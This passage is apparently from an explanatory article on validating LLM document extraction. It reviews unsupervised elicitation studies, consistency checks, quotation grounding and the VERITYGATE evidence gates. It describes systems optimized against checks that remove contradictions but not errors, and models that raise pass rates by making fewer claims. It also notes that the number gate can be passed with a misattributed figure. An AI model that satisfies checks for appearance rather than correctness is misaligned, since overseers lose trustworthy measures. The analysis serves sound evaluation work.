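Even so, a method based partly on consistency has produced good labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. Their score for a set of labels $D$ is

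$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labels})-I(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks an item, gives it the label the model rates most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

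The table shows accuracy after Llama models had learned from the labels. The last column gives the best accuracy of a Burns probe on the same task.

| Task | Coherence labels | Human or true labels | Burns probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a trick question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) | 63.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |
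| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) | not tested |

People got only about 60% right on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues concluded that predictability matters most, and that the consistency rules mainly prevent useless solutions. Without the rules, the search on the helpfulness task almost always gave every item the same label, which is very predictable.

The method can only find a distinction that the model already makes. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance. Anthropic adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because it needs many examples in the prompt. That would be a problem for most document extraction.

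Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why searching for coherent labels works. Many sets of labels are coherent, and the search favors those to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability, so the information about truth comes from the model's training data. Their main theorem covers learning from a few labels plus a preference for coherence. It supports relying on the pretrained model's expectations to the extent that they match the process that generates the real answers.

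Expectations based on a supplier's other invoices can favor an incorrect value. If the supplier nearly always charges 20% tax but charged 5% on one invoice, an incorrect record of 20% fits its other records better than the correct record of 5%.

### Later tests of the method

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, ran the published code on the helpfulness task with the settings that Wen's team confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a team without ground-truth labels could not have known when to stop.

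They also found that the trick-question task leaks information from the answer key, because its consistency rule groups the possible answers to each question by whether they are true. If the model easily identifies one answer in a group as false, the rule labels the rest of the group false as well. This leak may account for some of the 90.9%.

A method that needs much less compute did nearly as well. It feeds the model's own predictions back as examples and makes them consistent between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. But with about ten times as much training data, using correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy when the model kept training on labels it had just generated.

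In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then tested this method and several kinds of probe on harder data. They did not test Wen's original search. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

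Methods trained on examples that were at least 99% harmless had difficulty recognizing malicious computer commands. None that learned from those examples alone had an AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Most extracted records also tend to be right, so looking for the few wrong ones would involve a similar imbalance.

### When the check becomes a target

Contradictions are useful evidence because errors cause them. Once a developer uses a check for contradictions to choose or correct outputs, or to train the system, the system is rewarded for removing contradictions even if the errors remain.

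Retrying until an output passes every rule can still produce a wrong record. For a given document, let $a$ be the probability that an attempt is right and $k$ the probability that it is wrong but coherent. All other attempts contain contradictions. If the attempts are independent and the developer retries until one passes, the final record is right with probability $a/(a+k)$.

| | Clear page | Blurred page |
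|---|---|---|
| One attempt: right | 90% | 20% |
| One attempt: wrong, contradictory | 5% | 50% |
| One attempt: wrong, coherent | 5% | 30% |
| After retrying: right | 94.7% | 40% |
| After retrying: wrong, coherent | 5.3% | 60% |

Retrying reduces errors on both pages. But on the blurred page it removes every contradiction and only a quarter of the errors, and coherent errors double. It therefore removes the flags that would have sent half of the blurred pages to a reviewer. In the receipt study that kept the best of up to 16 outputs, many more records likewise passed the checks, but hardly any more were correct. In practice, attempts also repeat each other's errors, so the model would never produce a correct output for some documents, however often it tried.

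Training has the same weakness. A model can reduce a penalty for contradictions equally well by fixing the incorrect field or by changing the correct field to match it. Only the labels for the individual fields push it toward the fix. This is probably why consistency training reduced contradictions more than errors in several of the image studies, and why one penalty led a classifier to leave answers out.

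A developer can use some rules for retries and training and reserve others for measurement, so that the system isn't optimized to satisfy all of them. Where possible, the reserved rules should involve different fields from the rest, because changing a total to satisfy one equation also affects every other equation that contains that total.

### Checking values against the source

Rules compare a record only with itself, so the obvious remedy is to compare it with the document. This is commonly done by having the model supply a quotation for every value. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, did this for about 5.5 million facts, such as size and toxicity, on 409,820 species of plants and animals. The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse.

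| Question | How Wang checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quotation exist in the source? | A program searched the text for every quotation | 90.12% found |
| Does the quotation support the value? | Wang read 100 examples | 100 of 100 |
| Is the value true? | Wang judged 50 examples about toxicity | 50 of 50 |

Only the first check covers the whole dataset. Wang alone rated both samples, and with samples this small the true rates could be as low as about 96% and 93%. For the third check, Wang judged whether the value seemed right for the species without systematically comparing it with outside references.

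The program failed to find 536,000 quotations, although by Wang's description the software had already rejected any value whose quotation was not in the text. Wang points out that some quotations came from a separate summary card, but only about 246,000 values cite that card, so at least 290,000 of the missing quotations must have another cause. Wang suggests differences in how the database stores quotation marks, but doesn't say how many quotations this would explain.

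The quotation filter rejected 1,025,226 proposed values during extraction, while the schema's check on field names and allowed values rejected 9,546. Not all of the values the quotation filter rejected were wrong, since a model can paraphrase a sentence instead of quoting it and still draw the right value from it.

Checking an output against its source cannot reveal errors in the source. Here, another language model had written the species descriptions. If that model wrote that a poisonous plant is safe for cats, the extracted value would be wrong even though a real quotation fully supported it. An invoice with a printing error, or a page that the OCR software misread, creates the same problem.

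### Four checks on declared evidence

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a more elaborate source check. A program chose the best credit cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explained the choice in separate claims. For each claim, the model had to list the evidence, names and numbers it had used. Four checks, which Gupta calls gates, then tested whether:

- the cited evidence exists;
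- the names are on an approved list;
- the numbers appear somewhere in the evidence;
- the claim cites the right kind of evidence, so that a claim about an annual fee cites a fee calculation.

Three models explained 150 cases twice, once with the full evidence and once with only a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.15 passing claims per explanation with the full evidence and 2.36 with the summary. Gupta also sent failed claims back to the model once for repair. The results below are for explanations with the full evidence.

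| Model | Share of claims passing, before and after repair | Claims per explanation | Passing claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 8.1 → 6.2 | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 10.7 → 8.7 | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 13.7 → 12.3 | 7.15 → 6.67 |

The pass rate rose for all three models, but largely because they made fewer claims. The number of passing claims fell for Llama and Claude, and the small increase for GPT-4o mini could be chance. A source check can therefore become a target just as a cross-field rule can, and a team that reported only the pass rate would have mistaken these results for a clear improvement.

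The low pass rates don't mean that most claims were false. After repair, all 841 of Claude's failed claims cited the wrong kind of evidence, and only one also had a bad number. The original prompt didn't list which kind each claim needed. Other claims failed because of formatting, such as when the model wrote 6000.0 and the list had 6000.00. Three people checked whether the names and numbers in 25 claims appeared in the evidence. The sample excluded claims that had failed the fourth gate. Where there was a clear majority, it agreed with the program on only half of the claims.

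The gates also miss real errors. In one case, a claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the approved list, but the model had declared no names or numbers, so the gates had nothing to check. The rules themselves leave a more serious gap, because the number gate accepts any number that appears anywhere in the evidence, typically a list of 80 to 110 numbers. As with the desk lamp given the office chair's price, a claim can give one card's fee as another's and pass all four gates.

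### What each check would catch on an invoice

Quotations and cross-field rules miss different errors, so it makes sense to use both. The table applies them to the errors in this section.

| Error | Cross-field rules | Quotation exists | Quotation supports the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another invoice in the same bundle | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tax and total calculated from a misread subtotal | Miss it | Catches it, unless those numbers appear elsewhere | Catches it |
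| Year of death left blank | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Two digits swapped in the invoice number | Miss it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Prices of two items swapped | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it, if the quotation includes the whole row |
| Total misread by the OCR software | Catch it, if the other amounts are right | Misses it | Misses it |

The last column assumes a reliable judge. A person is slow, and a language model may misread the text the same way the extractor did. The quotation must also be long enough to show what the value refers to, since "60.00" alone supports any field with that amount.

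When a model reads the wrong invoice in a bundle, the location of a quotation is more useful for detecting the error than its wording. If the model gives a page number with each quotation, a program can check that every field comes from the pages of the intended invoice. This works only if someone has recorded where each invoice begins and ends.
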